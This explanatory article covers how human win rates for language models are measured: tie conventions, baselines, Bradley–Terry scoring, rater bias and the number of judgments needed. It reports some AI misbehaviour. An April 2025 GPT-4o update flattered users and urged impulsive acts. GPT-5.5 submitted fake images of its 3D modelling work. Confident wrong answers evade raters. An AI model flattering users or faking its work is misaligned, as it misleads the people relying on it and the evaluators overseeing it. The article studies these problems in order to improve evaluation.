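# Human win-rate evaluation of language models: what it costs and how the choice of raters biases it

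## What is a human win rate, and how is it measured?

A human win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one language model's answer to another's. Developers use it for tasks that have no single correct answer, such as drafting a letter or summarising a meeting, but where people still like some answers better than others. For example, a company can use it to find out whether people prefer its new model to the old one or to a competitor's.

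An item is one prompt with its two answers. Raters are the people who compare the answers, and a judgment is one rater's verdict of win, loss or tie on one item. The rater pool is all the raters whose judgments enter one evaluation. The baseline is the model that the evaluated model is compared against, and it usually stays the same throughout.

### One evaluation, step by step

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for business customers, describes a fairly typical procedure. Raters wrote most of the prompts from scratch, because competing models might already have been trained on published ones. They aimed to include several requirements in each prompt. A request for a summary with a length limit, for example, has two. After automatic filtering, about 800 prompts remained, of which 350 were general, 150 involved reasoning or mathematics, and 300 involved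 code.

The mix of prompts can change which model wins. Against DeepSeek V3, Command A had a win rate of 49.0% on the general prompts and 54.7% on code.

Both models then answer every prompt, and their settings matter. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared models with human professionals on office work. The researchers turned on web search and a code interpreter for OpenAI's own models, and ran Anthropic's Claude through its normal user interface so that it could create files. Strictly speaking, the raters were therefore comparing models equipped with particular tools.

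Raters should not know who wrote which answer, because authorship labels can change their judgments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose between literary passages by human authors and by AI. They picked the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) similarly found that readers thought better of AI-written advice when it carried an expert's label than when it carried none.

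Raters can still see a model's style when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the contents unchanged, and they warn that their expert raters may still have guessed where some answers came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The order of the two answers must also be random. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human preferences, raters chose the second answer slightly more often than the first, with a gap of 5.1%. The answer they read last may have impressed them more, or better models may have supplied the second answer more often. Random ordering deals with both possibilities. A rater who always picks the second answer then splits their votes about evenly between the two models, which pulls the win rate towards 50%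 but favours neither model.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same precautions to whole conversations. Their 530 participants talked with four models side by side. The models appeared in random positions under labels such as "Model A", which the experimenters reassigned for each topic.

In the Command A evaluation, raters first scored each answer separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and could mark common kinds of failure. They then stated a preference on a five-point scale (A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B much better). On average, 65 raters contributed to one run of 800 items, or about twelve items each if every item went to a single rater. *EmoStance* (2026), a study of empathetic dialogue, also collected 800 judgments, but from 20 raters who made 40 each, so each rater's taste had about three times as much influence on the result.

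### Counting wins and ties

Cohere merges the strong and the slight preferences before counting, which leaves wins, ties and losses. (Keeping all five points in the calculation did not change how the models ranked, though the company found that the finer scale gave raters more confidence in their choices.) The formula is:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose a model gets 400 wins, 120 ties and 280 losses in 800 judgments. Counting each tie as half a win gives it 460 wins out of 800, a win rate of 57.5%. Two models that people like equally well would each score 50%. The margin is the difference between the true win rate and 50%, estimated here as 7.5 percentage points.

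Merging strong and slight preferences means the win rate measures how often people preferred a model but not how strongly. A model that wins most of its comparisons narrowly and loses the rest badly can still have a win rate well above 50%.

Evaluators also differ over ties, and with 120 of them the choice moves the result a good deal.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result | Score of two equal models with 120 ties |
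|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 460 / 800 | 57.5% | 50% |
| Left out | 400 / 680 | 58.8% | 50% |
| Same as a loss | 400 / 800 | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Same as a win | 520 / 800 | 65.0% | 57.5% |

All four conventions, or close variants, are in use. *EmoStance* leaves ties out. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which tested simulated judges' questions on law students and researchers, reports both a "strict" rate of outright wins and a "weighted" rate with partial credit for ties, which differed little. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best of their seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure counts each tie as a full win, so the model would fall further below 50% if ties counted as half a win. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the GDPval results, reports the win rate and the wins-plus-ties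 rate separately. Two published figures are directly comparable only if both treat ties the same way, because under the wins-plus-ties convention a model can score 57.5% against one of equal quality.

A tie can also mean that the raters disagreed. In its weighted win rate, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* counted an item as a tie when two raters chose opposite answers, as well as when raters saw no difference. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) had three raters judge each item and kept only the majority's verdict, so a two-to-one split counted the same as a unanimous vote.

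### Why the baseline matters

A win rate describes a pair of models, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing both. On the same general prompts and under the same procedure, Command A's win rate was 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 47.2% against the newer GPT-4.5 Preview. On reasoning prompts the range was wider, from 71.7% against the Llama model to 30.7% against GPT-4.5 Preview.

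A fixed baseline is useful for tracking progress. Cohere compared an early version of Command A with GPT-4o, then did the same with the finished version. Command A's win rate on code prompts rose from 30.0% to 46.8%. Because the opponent was the same both times, Cohere could attribute the gain to its final round of training.

The baseline can also be human work. GDPval used work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, so a 50% win rate is easy to interpret: experts in the field prefer the model's work as often as the professionals'. Patwardhan and colleagues note that increasingly strong models could later replace the professionals as the baseline, so that the test can always measure further improvement.

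When the baseline is weak, strong models all score close to 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart. AlpacaEval, an early automatic leaderboard, used a language model instead of people as the judge, but the arithmetic would be the same with people. Its first baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 scored 95.3% against it, Anthropic's Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. All three beat the baseline on most items, and those items didn't help rank them. The 2.3-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT was only about twice the standard error of either score. Version 2.0 of the leaderboard moved to a much stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo.

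A very strong baseline causes the same problem. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the baseline, on 750 prompts with machine judges. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on roughly 500 of the prompts, so two thirds of the comparisons didn't help tell the others apart. The researchers then compared each resulting ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated. With one of the machine judges, tau was 0.32 when o3 was the baseline and 0.58 when it was Qwen3 32B, a weaker model. The researchers recommend a middling model as the baseline for a leaderboard, and no common baseline when comparing only two or three models.

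### Many models on one scale

Comparing every model with every other removes the need to choose a baseline, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to cover them all, against 16,500 for a single baseline. On a public voting site, the match-ups are also uneven. New models arrive while old ones leave, and if one model has faced mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones, their raw win rates are not comparable.

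The usual answer is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one score per model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each competitor i has a strength s, a positive number, and:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A model with strength 3 should thus beat a model with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Only the ratio of strengths matters, so the analyst can fix one model's strength at any convenient value. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The analyst can compare two models even if raters never judged them against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

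A weak baseline can make a large difference between two models look small. If the baseline, text-davinci-003, is given a strength of 1 in the formula, GPT-4's 95.3% win rate implies a strength of about 20, and Claude's 88.4% implies about 7.6. If the formula holds, GPT-4 should beat Claude in a direct comparison about 73% of the time, although their win rates on the leaderboard differ by only about seven points.

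A plain win rate ranks models much as the Bradley–Terry model does when match-ups are spread evenly, but less so when they are uneven. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on human judgments from two sources. In a controlled data set, where each of 11 models had just over 500 match-ups, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. In data from Chatbot Arena, where some models had fewer than a thousand match-ups and others up to 30,000, the correlation was 0.91. A developer comparing one new model with one rival can therefore use the simple percentage. The Bradley–Terry model is more useful where opponents vary, as in *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data analysts from users' choices between pairs of analyses. That study also adds a term to the formula to correct for users' preference for one position on the screen.

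Some leaderboards have used Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess that updates scores after each comparison. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) shuffled the order of 1,000 simulated results between two closely matched models. The ratings could differ with each ordering, and became stable only when averaged over 100 or more orderings. Bradley–Terry scores do not depend on order because they are calculated from all the results at once. However, Daynauth and colleagues found that Elo predicted unseen results more accurately on the uneven Arena data.

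The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) points out, so analysts use a weighted version. It also assumes that all the language models fit on a single scale from worst to best. Fang and colleagues note that no set of strengths can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

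### Where the raters come from

Evaluators find raters in three main ways. Many companies hire and train contractors, who can work on confidential models and on prompts that need some expertise. Others use paid crowd platforms such as Prolific, where *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* recruited 428 people at $16 an hour. Public sites such as Chatbot Arena rely on volunteers, who type in their own prompt, see two answers and vote.

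However the raters are recruited, a win rate can mislead for two separate reasons, and most questions about its cost and fairness come from one of them. The first is chance. Another 800 judgments, from other raters on other prompts, would give a somewhat different percentage, and if the margin is small, the winner could change. Paying for more judgments reduces this error.

The other is bias, which arises when the raters differ from the target population, the people whose preferences the win rate is meant to represent. The 428 Prolific raters were all native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. Kirk and colleagues drew their participants from an earlier pool of 1,500 people in 75 countries. That pool included census-matched samples from Britain and the United States, but it still leaned towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

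Adding more raters doesn't correct a sample that doesn't represent the model's users. For example, suppose half of a model's users are programmers, who prefer it to the baseline 60% of the time, and the other half prefer it 35% of the time. Its win rate among all users is 47.5%, so it loses to the baseline. If nine in ten raters are programmers, the evaluation will tend towards 57.5%, and recruiting ten times as many raters from the same source would only make that wrong result look more certain.

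## Why is the human win rate treated as the gold standard?

Researchers check most cheaper measures against human verdicts, even though a win rate can mislead through chance or a skewed rater pool. Huang, Shen and colleagues write in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) that Chatbot Arena and similar sites have become "a gold standard for assessing the capabilities of leading LLMs". Much of that status goes back to work at OpenAI between 2020 and 2022, when researchers trained language models on human preferences and also used human preferences to judge the results.

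### From summaries to InstructGPT

Developers used to train summarising models mainly to imitate human-written summaries. They then scored the models with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, considered both imitation and ROUGE rough proxies for quality. They showed raters two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model that predicts raters' choices, then trained the summarising model to write summaries that score highest on the reward model.

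They measured success by preference too, comparing each model's summary with the one written by the post's own author. Raters preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Length explains some of the difference, because the preference-trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about five percentage points, though one with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time.

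Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the much wider range of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's models. They retrained GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and raters preferred its answers to the original's 85% of the time. The figure dropped to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. To compare all their models, the researchers chose a baseline from the middle of the range, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues later recommended, in 2026.

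It makes sense to judge a model trained on human preferences by human preferences, but if raters habitually overlook some fault, training won't remove it and the win rate won't show it.

### The case for the standard

The main argument for using human raters is that most requests have no answer key. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample, about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks, many of which a program can mark. This training did little to produce answers that raters liked. Against the same baseline, the FLAN and T0 models had win rates of 29.8% and 26.8%, while InstructGPT had 73.4%.

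A human-written reference is not necessarily the best answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred a news article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed with the raters when they checked by hand.

Evaluators can also write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must meet. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tried this for freelance projects and found it often wasn't enough, because a design could satisfy every point and still fall short of professional standards. Rubrics seem to work better when the evaluators know the job well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used them in *We tried to automate Epoch* to grade models on their own organisation's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A rubric can also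 show whether work is good enough to use, which a win over another model can't. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) found that none of six models met the standard the organisation sets for employees. Open-ended work can therefore be graded without preferences, though people still have to decide what goes into the rubric.

The second argument is that the person who makes a request has the authority to judge the response. Someone who asks for a friendlier version of an email is the best judge of whether the result is friendlier. This is convincing for tone, taste and convenience, as long as the rater is the person who made the request. Often the rater is someone else. InstructGPT's raters, for example, were contractors who had to guess what customers had meant by their prompts.

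In their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment. They hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves, and trained the raters to agree with them. After training, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Stiennon and colleagues thought it acceptable for researchers to set the standard for summaries, where most people want much the same thing. For more contested tasks, they wrote that the people the technology affects should help define good behaviour and work as raters.

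The third argument is that cheaper measures need to be checked against new human judgments as models improve, because they can stop working. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' imitation-trained models. On summaries from the better, preference-trained models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

However, agreement with human raters shows only that a measure predicts their judgments. If raters tend to miss false statements, a machine judge that catches them will agree with the raters less often than one that also misses them, so it will look like the worse judge when judges are tested by their agreement with raters.

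### Confident answers and hidden errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) report in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters miss false statements. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models and by people. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

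Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. False statements and statements that misreported the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they appeared in under 1% of answers in this sample, so the result means little.

Raters also struggled to judge facts separately from their general impression of an answer. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request.

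In a second experiment, the researchers varied the models' tone with a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
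|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers had the most factual errors, but raters reported the fewest in them. The raters' figure was less than a tenth of the researchers' for confident answers, compared with a little over half for cautious ones. The pattern was the same for statements that misreported the prompt, which raters found in 2.6% of confident answers and the researchers found in 19.3%.

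Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more assured. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

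The study has limits. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The raters scored answers, which differs slightly from choosing a winner, and the models date from 2023. The raters may also have rushed. They were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers and the median rater earned more than £13 an hour. At that rate, the rater spent under three minutes checking two answers for a list of errors. The researchers expect trained and motivated raters to do better.

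*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites similar evidence from a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that shared their stance, while advanced language models gave more weight to correctness. Overall, there is good evidence that quick, casual judgments undercount factual errors, but weaker evidence that careful experts' judgments do.

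### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, users' approval misled OpenAI, even though people who use a model for their own purposes should be its most authoritative raters. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

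OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its checks. Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update, and the automatic tests looked good as well. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

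User approval had also helped to cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so this bias affected both the training and the test.

OpenAI published no win rates for the GPT-4o update, so it isn't clear how strongly users preferred it, and side-by-side choices were only part of the evidence. Still, the case is a serious problem for the argument from authority, because these were real users asking their own questions, so no contractor had to guess what they wanted. They knew whether they liked an answer, but they couldn't tell from a single answer how steady agreement would affect them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company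 had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The only warning came from human testers, so the episode doesn't count against human judgment in general. These testers had spent far longer with the model than it takes to compare two answers. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when user tests look good.

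### Human professionals as the baseline

OpenAI's GDPval avoids the problem of hurried, inexpert raters. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their real work, and compared models with people on 220 of them. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and may involve spreadsheets, slides or video. Raters came from the same occupation as the task and spent more than an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three raters judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model.

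Presentation still had a large effect on the win rates. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and was strongest on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults, among other things, its win rate rose by five points. Preferring better presentation isn't necessarily a bias, because a client who pays for a slide deck wants it to look right, but it means a win rate alone can't show which model is more accurate.

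The experts also disagreed fairly often, with two of them reaching the same verdict 71% of the time. OpenAI's machine judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but the researchers still recommend human raters.

A win rate counts every loss equally, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. These experts judged nearly half of it usable but not as good as the professional's, 23% better than the professional's, and about 29% bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the total was catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. An employer might accept a model whose work is often slightly worse than a professional's, but not one that occasionally makes dangerous mistakes.

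Claude Opus 4.1 had the best GDPval score in the October 2025 paper, with 47.6% wins and ties, but newer models have since overtaken that generation. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA, an offshoot run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The Remote Labor Index uses a human baseline too, but produced a very different result in the same month. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 complete projects, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Raters compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is as good as the freelancer's or better. In October 2025 the best agent reached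 2.5%.

Much of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval's prompts supply all the context, and many of its tasks resemble ordinary office work, which models already did well. The index uses whole projects, often in visual or technical fields where models did badly. Saying a model is "as good as a professional" therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies the tasks.

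Mazeika and colleagues report that their raters agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Agreement was easy because almost every project failed. Two raters who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. The 94% figure is therefore little evidence of how well raters agree on work that a client might plausibly accept.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.2%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Both figures come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update by the Center for AI Safety, which co-developed the index. Claude Opus 4.8 was second in July with 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 was third with 6.3%. The comparison wasn't quite even, since Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the others $50. US export controls also interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 of the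 240 projects, but it would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

Ties count as wins, as they do in GDPval's headline figure, so a score of 50% would not mean that a model matched freelancers. Fable 5 scored 16.1%, so it fell short on more than eight in ten projects.

The July update also supports the argument that cheap measures need human checks. The Center for AI Safety adjusted machine judges to match human verdicts on older models, then tried them on new ones. The judges ranked the new models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its work, and a rater could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. People are the better judges here because they make such checks, and a person who only glanced at the images would have made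 the same mistake as the machine.

### What preference leaves open

A well-run win rate can show that people similar to the raters find one model's answers more helpful on reading them. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true, and the InstructGPT researchers tested that separately. They found that truthfulness mostly improved along with preference. When working from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

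The smallest InstructGPT was an exception. Raters preferred it to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, but it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of its own size, and nobody could have told this from the win rate.

Safety is harder still to judge by reading, because harm often depends on what someone does with an answer. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether each answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation, so they asked about visible features instead, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. In their separate tests for social bias, InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3, despite its 85% win rate. Petrova and colleagues let people chat with two models at once, and 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of the verdicts on which model was better overall. The models may have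 been equally safe, or ordinary conversation may not have revealed a difference.

Instructions to raters can help a little, but raters can only act on the errors and dangers they notice. While collecting training data, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those.

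Even the most careful rater can't judge long-run benefit. An expert can spend an hour comparing two pieces of financial advice and still not know which would leave the client better off in five years. To find that out, evaluators would have to follow the people who took the advice.

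## How many judgments does it take to tell two models apart?

The number depends mostly on how close the two models are. If people truly prefer one model 60% of the time, about 260 judgments will usually show this preference, but at 52% it takes about 6,600. Several hundred judgments can therefore identify a clearly better model, but they will often miss the small improvements that developers want to measure.

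### The sample-size rule

If two models are equally good, each judgment is like a coin toss (leaving ties aside for now). In 100 judgments, one of the models will often win 54 or 55 times by luck. An evaluator therefore needs a higher threshold, which researchers usually set so that two equal models would cross it only 5% of the time. A result beyond this threshold is called statistically significant at the 5% level.

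The evaluator also wants high statistical power, which is the chance of crossing the threshold when one model really is better. An evaluation with 90% power misses a real difference of the specified size one time in ten.

These two requirements determine the number of judgments, n. The typical random error in a win rate near 50%, known as the standard error, is 0.5/√n, or five percentage points with 100 judgments. For a 5% significance level, the observed win rate must be at least 1.960 standard errors from 50%. For 90% power, the true win rate must lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that bad luck pulls the observed figure back across it only one time in ten. The margin, the distance between the true win rate and 50%, must therefore be 3.242 standard errors:

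margin = 3.242 × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives:

n = 3.242² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63 / margin²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this rule for planning human evaluations. The rule uses the margin as a fraction, so a win rate of 60% has a margin of 0.10.

| True win rate | Margin | Judgments needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
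| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments. The rule is a good approximation. For a win rate of 65%, it gives 117 judgments. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculated 114 for the same significance level and power.

The formula also gives the smallest margin that an evaluation of a given size can reliably detect. For 800 judgments, that margin is 5.7 percentage points. Cohere's evaluation of Command A had 350 general prompts, and with one judgment on each, the smallest detectable margin would be 8.7 points. Command A's win rates against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 Preview on those prompts were both within three points of 50%, too close to show which model people prefer.

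### How close are real models?

Lee estimated the margins between real models from public votes on Chatbot Arena. The analysis covered 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive judgments (wins or losses).

Lee dropped ties because they don't favour either model, and described the resulting estimates as a best case. In the median pair, 11.4% of judgments were ties. Among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less, the figure was 21.1%, so ties are most common in the comparisons that already need the most judgments. An evaluator who needs 731 decisive judgments and expects 21% ties would need about 930 judgments in all.

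In most of the 34 pairs, the two models were easy to tell apart. The median margin was 0.32, meaning the better model won 82% of the time, and 26 judgments would be enough to detect a margin that large. Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins, but that was not true of the Arena pairs. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes and so are more likely to reach 200.

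Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) were difficult to compare, with margins of 0.10 or less. Lee writes that such pairs need 500 or more judgments. The rule gives about 506 for the group's median margin of 0.072, so three of the six pairs need more than about 500 judgments and three need fewer. For a margin of 0.10, the largest possible in this group, the rule gives only 263. Lee puts the typical Arena budget at no more than 500 judgments per pair.

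Six pairs are too few to say precisely how common near-ties are. Lee also found margins of 0.10 or less in 41% of 66 model pairs on BigCodeArena, where people compare working code, and in 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons of AI-generated images. But some of those comparisons had as few as ten decisive judgments, too few to estimate a margin well.

Near-ties are now normal among the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's best model 22 points ahead of OpenAI's on Arena in March 2026. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Detecting a lead that small through head-to-head comparisons of the two models would take about 2,600 judgments.

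The top two models are closer still. On Arena's text leaderboard (2026) for November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was seven points ahead of its Gemini 4 Argon. That lead implies a win rate of 51%, and it would take about 26,000 direct comparisons to tell the two apart. Arena needs fewer because it also uses each model's results against other opponents. Even so, a seven-point lead is too small to settle which model is better. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on that week's rankings, lists an uncertainty of ±10 points for Carbon after 4,262 votes and ±5 for Argon after 27,193.

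### Can a better choice of prompts reduce the number?

Lee examined mathematically whether an evaluator can save judgments by concentrating on the prompts that best separate the models. Suppose prompts fall into types, such as coding and letter-writing, and the margin differs from type to type. The evidence from one judgment grows with the square of the margin, so one judgment on a type with a margin of 0.20 provides about as much evidence as four on a type with a margin of 0.10. If the evaluator can find a few types with large margins, concentrating on them reduces the number of judgments needed.

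If the two models differ by a similar small amount on every type of prompt, moving judgments from one type to another only replaces weak evidence with equally weak evidence. Neglecting a type also risks missing a difference that exists mainly there. Lee proves that, in the worst case, no method does substantially better than allocating judgments in proportion to each type's share of the prompts. The evaluator can then get stronger evidence only by collecting more judgments or changing the prompts.

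Two-stage screening can help when a few prompt types account for much of the difference between two models. The evaluator first collects a few judgments on every type, then collects the rest on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest apparent margins. Lee tried this by resampling existing human judgments. On Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, screening did not raise statistical power on average and sometimes lowered it, because the first-stage estimates were too noisy.

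The results were slightly better on MT-Bench, a curated set of prompts with structured tasks. Across 15 pairs of models, screening raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, so an evaluation would still miss a real difference more than nine times in ten on average. One pair gained 17.5 percentage points, but most gained nothing.

Concentrating on some types of prompt can also distort the win rate, because a model that wins on those may lose on others. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) acknowledge a similar risk with their own method, which puts the pairs of answers that differ most first. They estimated the difference from the probabilities that models assigned to their own words. For two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, this order cut ties by about 54% in the first fifth of the items. For Flan-T5 against Dolly, a model from another family, it produced slightly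 more ties than random order.

More recent methods of choosing prompts reduce the number of judgments needed only slightly. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict which prompts would produce a clear preference. This method needed fewer judgments than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials, where 50% would mean no advantage.

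They saved much more by stopping each comparison as soon as the evidence was strong enough. An evaluator can't do this with an ordinary significance test. Checking after every judgment and stopping at the first significant result gives random variation many chances to cross the threshold, so the test would declare a winner between two equal models far more than 5% of the time.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' test works like placing a stake on each model that grows or shrinks with every judgment. The evaluator stops when either stake has grown twentyfold. If a model is not better, the chance that its stake ever grows that much is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

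To rank many models, the researchers combined this test with a sorting procedure that avoids comparing every pair. They needed only 7% to 22% of the available votes. For 46 models on Arena, their ranking matched people's preferences 61.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking that used all the votes. A developer comparing only two models would miss most of this saving, because they can stop early but have no other pairs to skip.

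Curated prompts might make each judgment more informative. When Lee compared the same pairs of models on Arena and MT-Bench, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. Arena's users ask about anything, so a model may win on one request and lose on the next. MT-Bench's prompts are structured tasks, and the same model wins on them more consistently, so a small sample of them is more likely to identify the right winner than an Arena sample of the same size.

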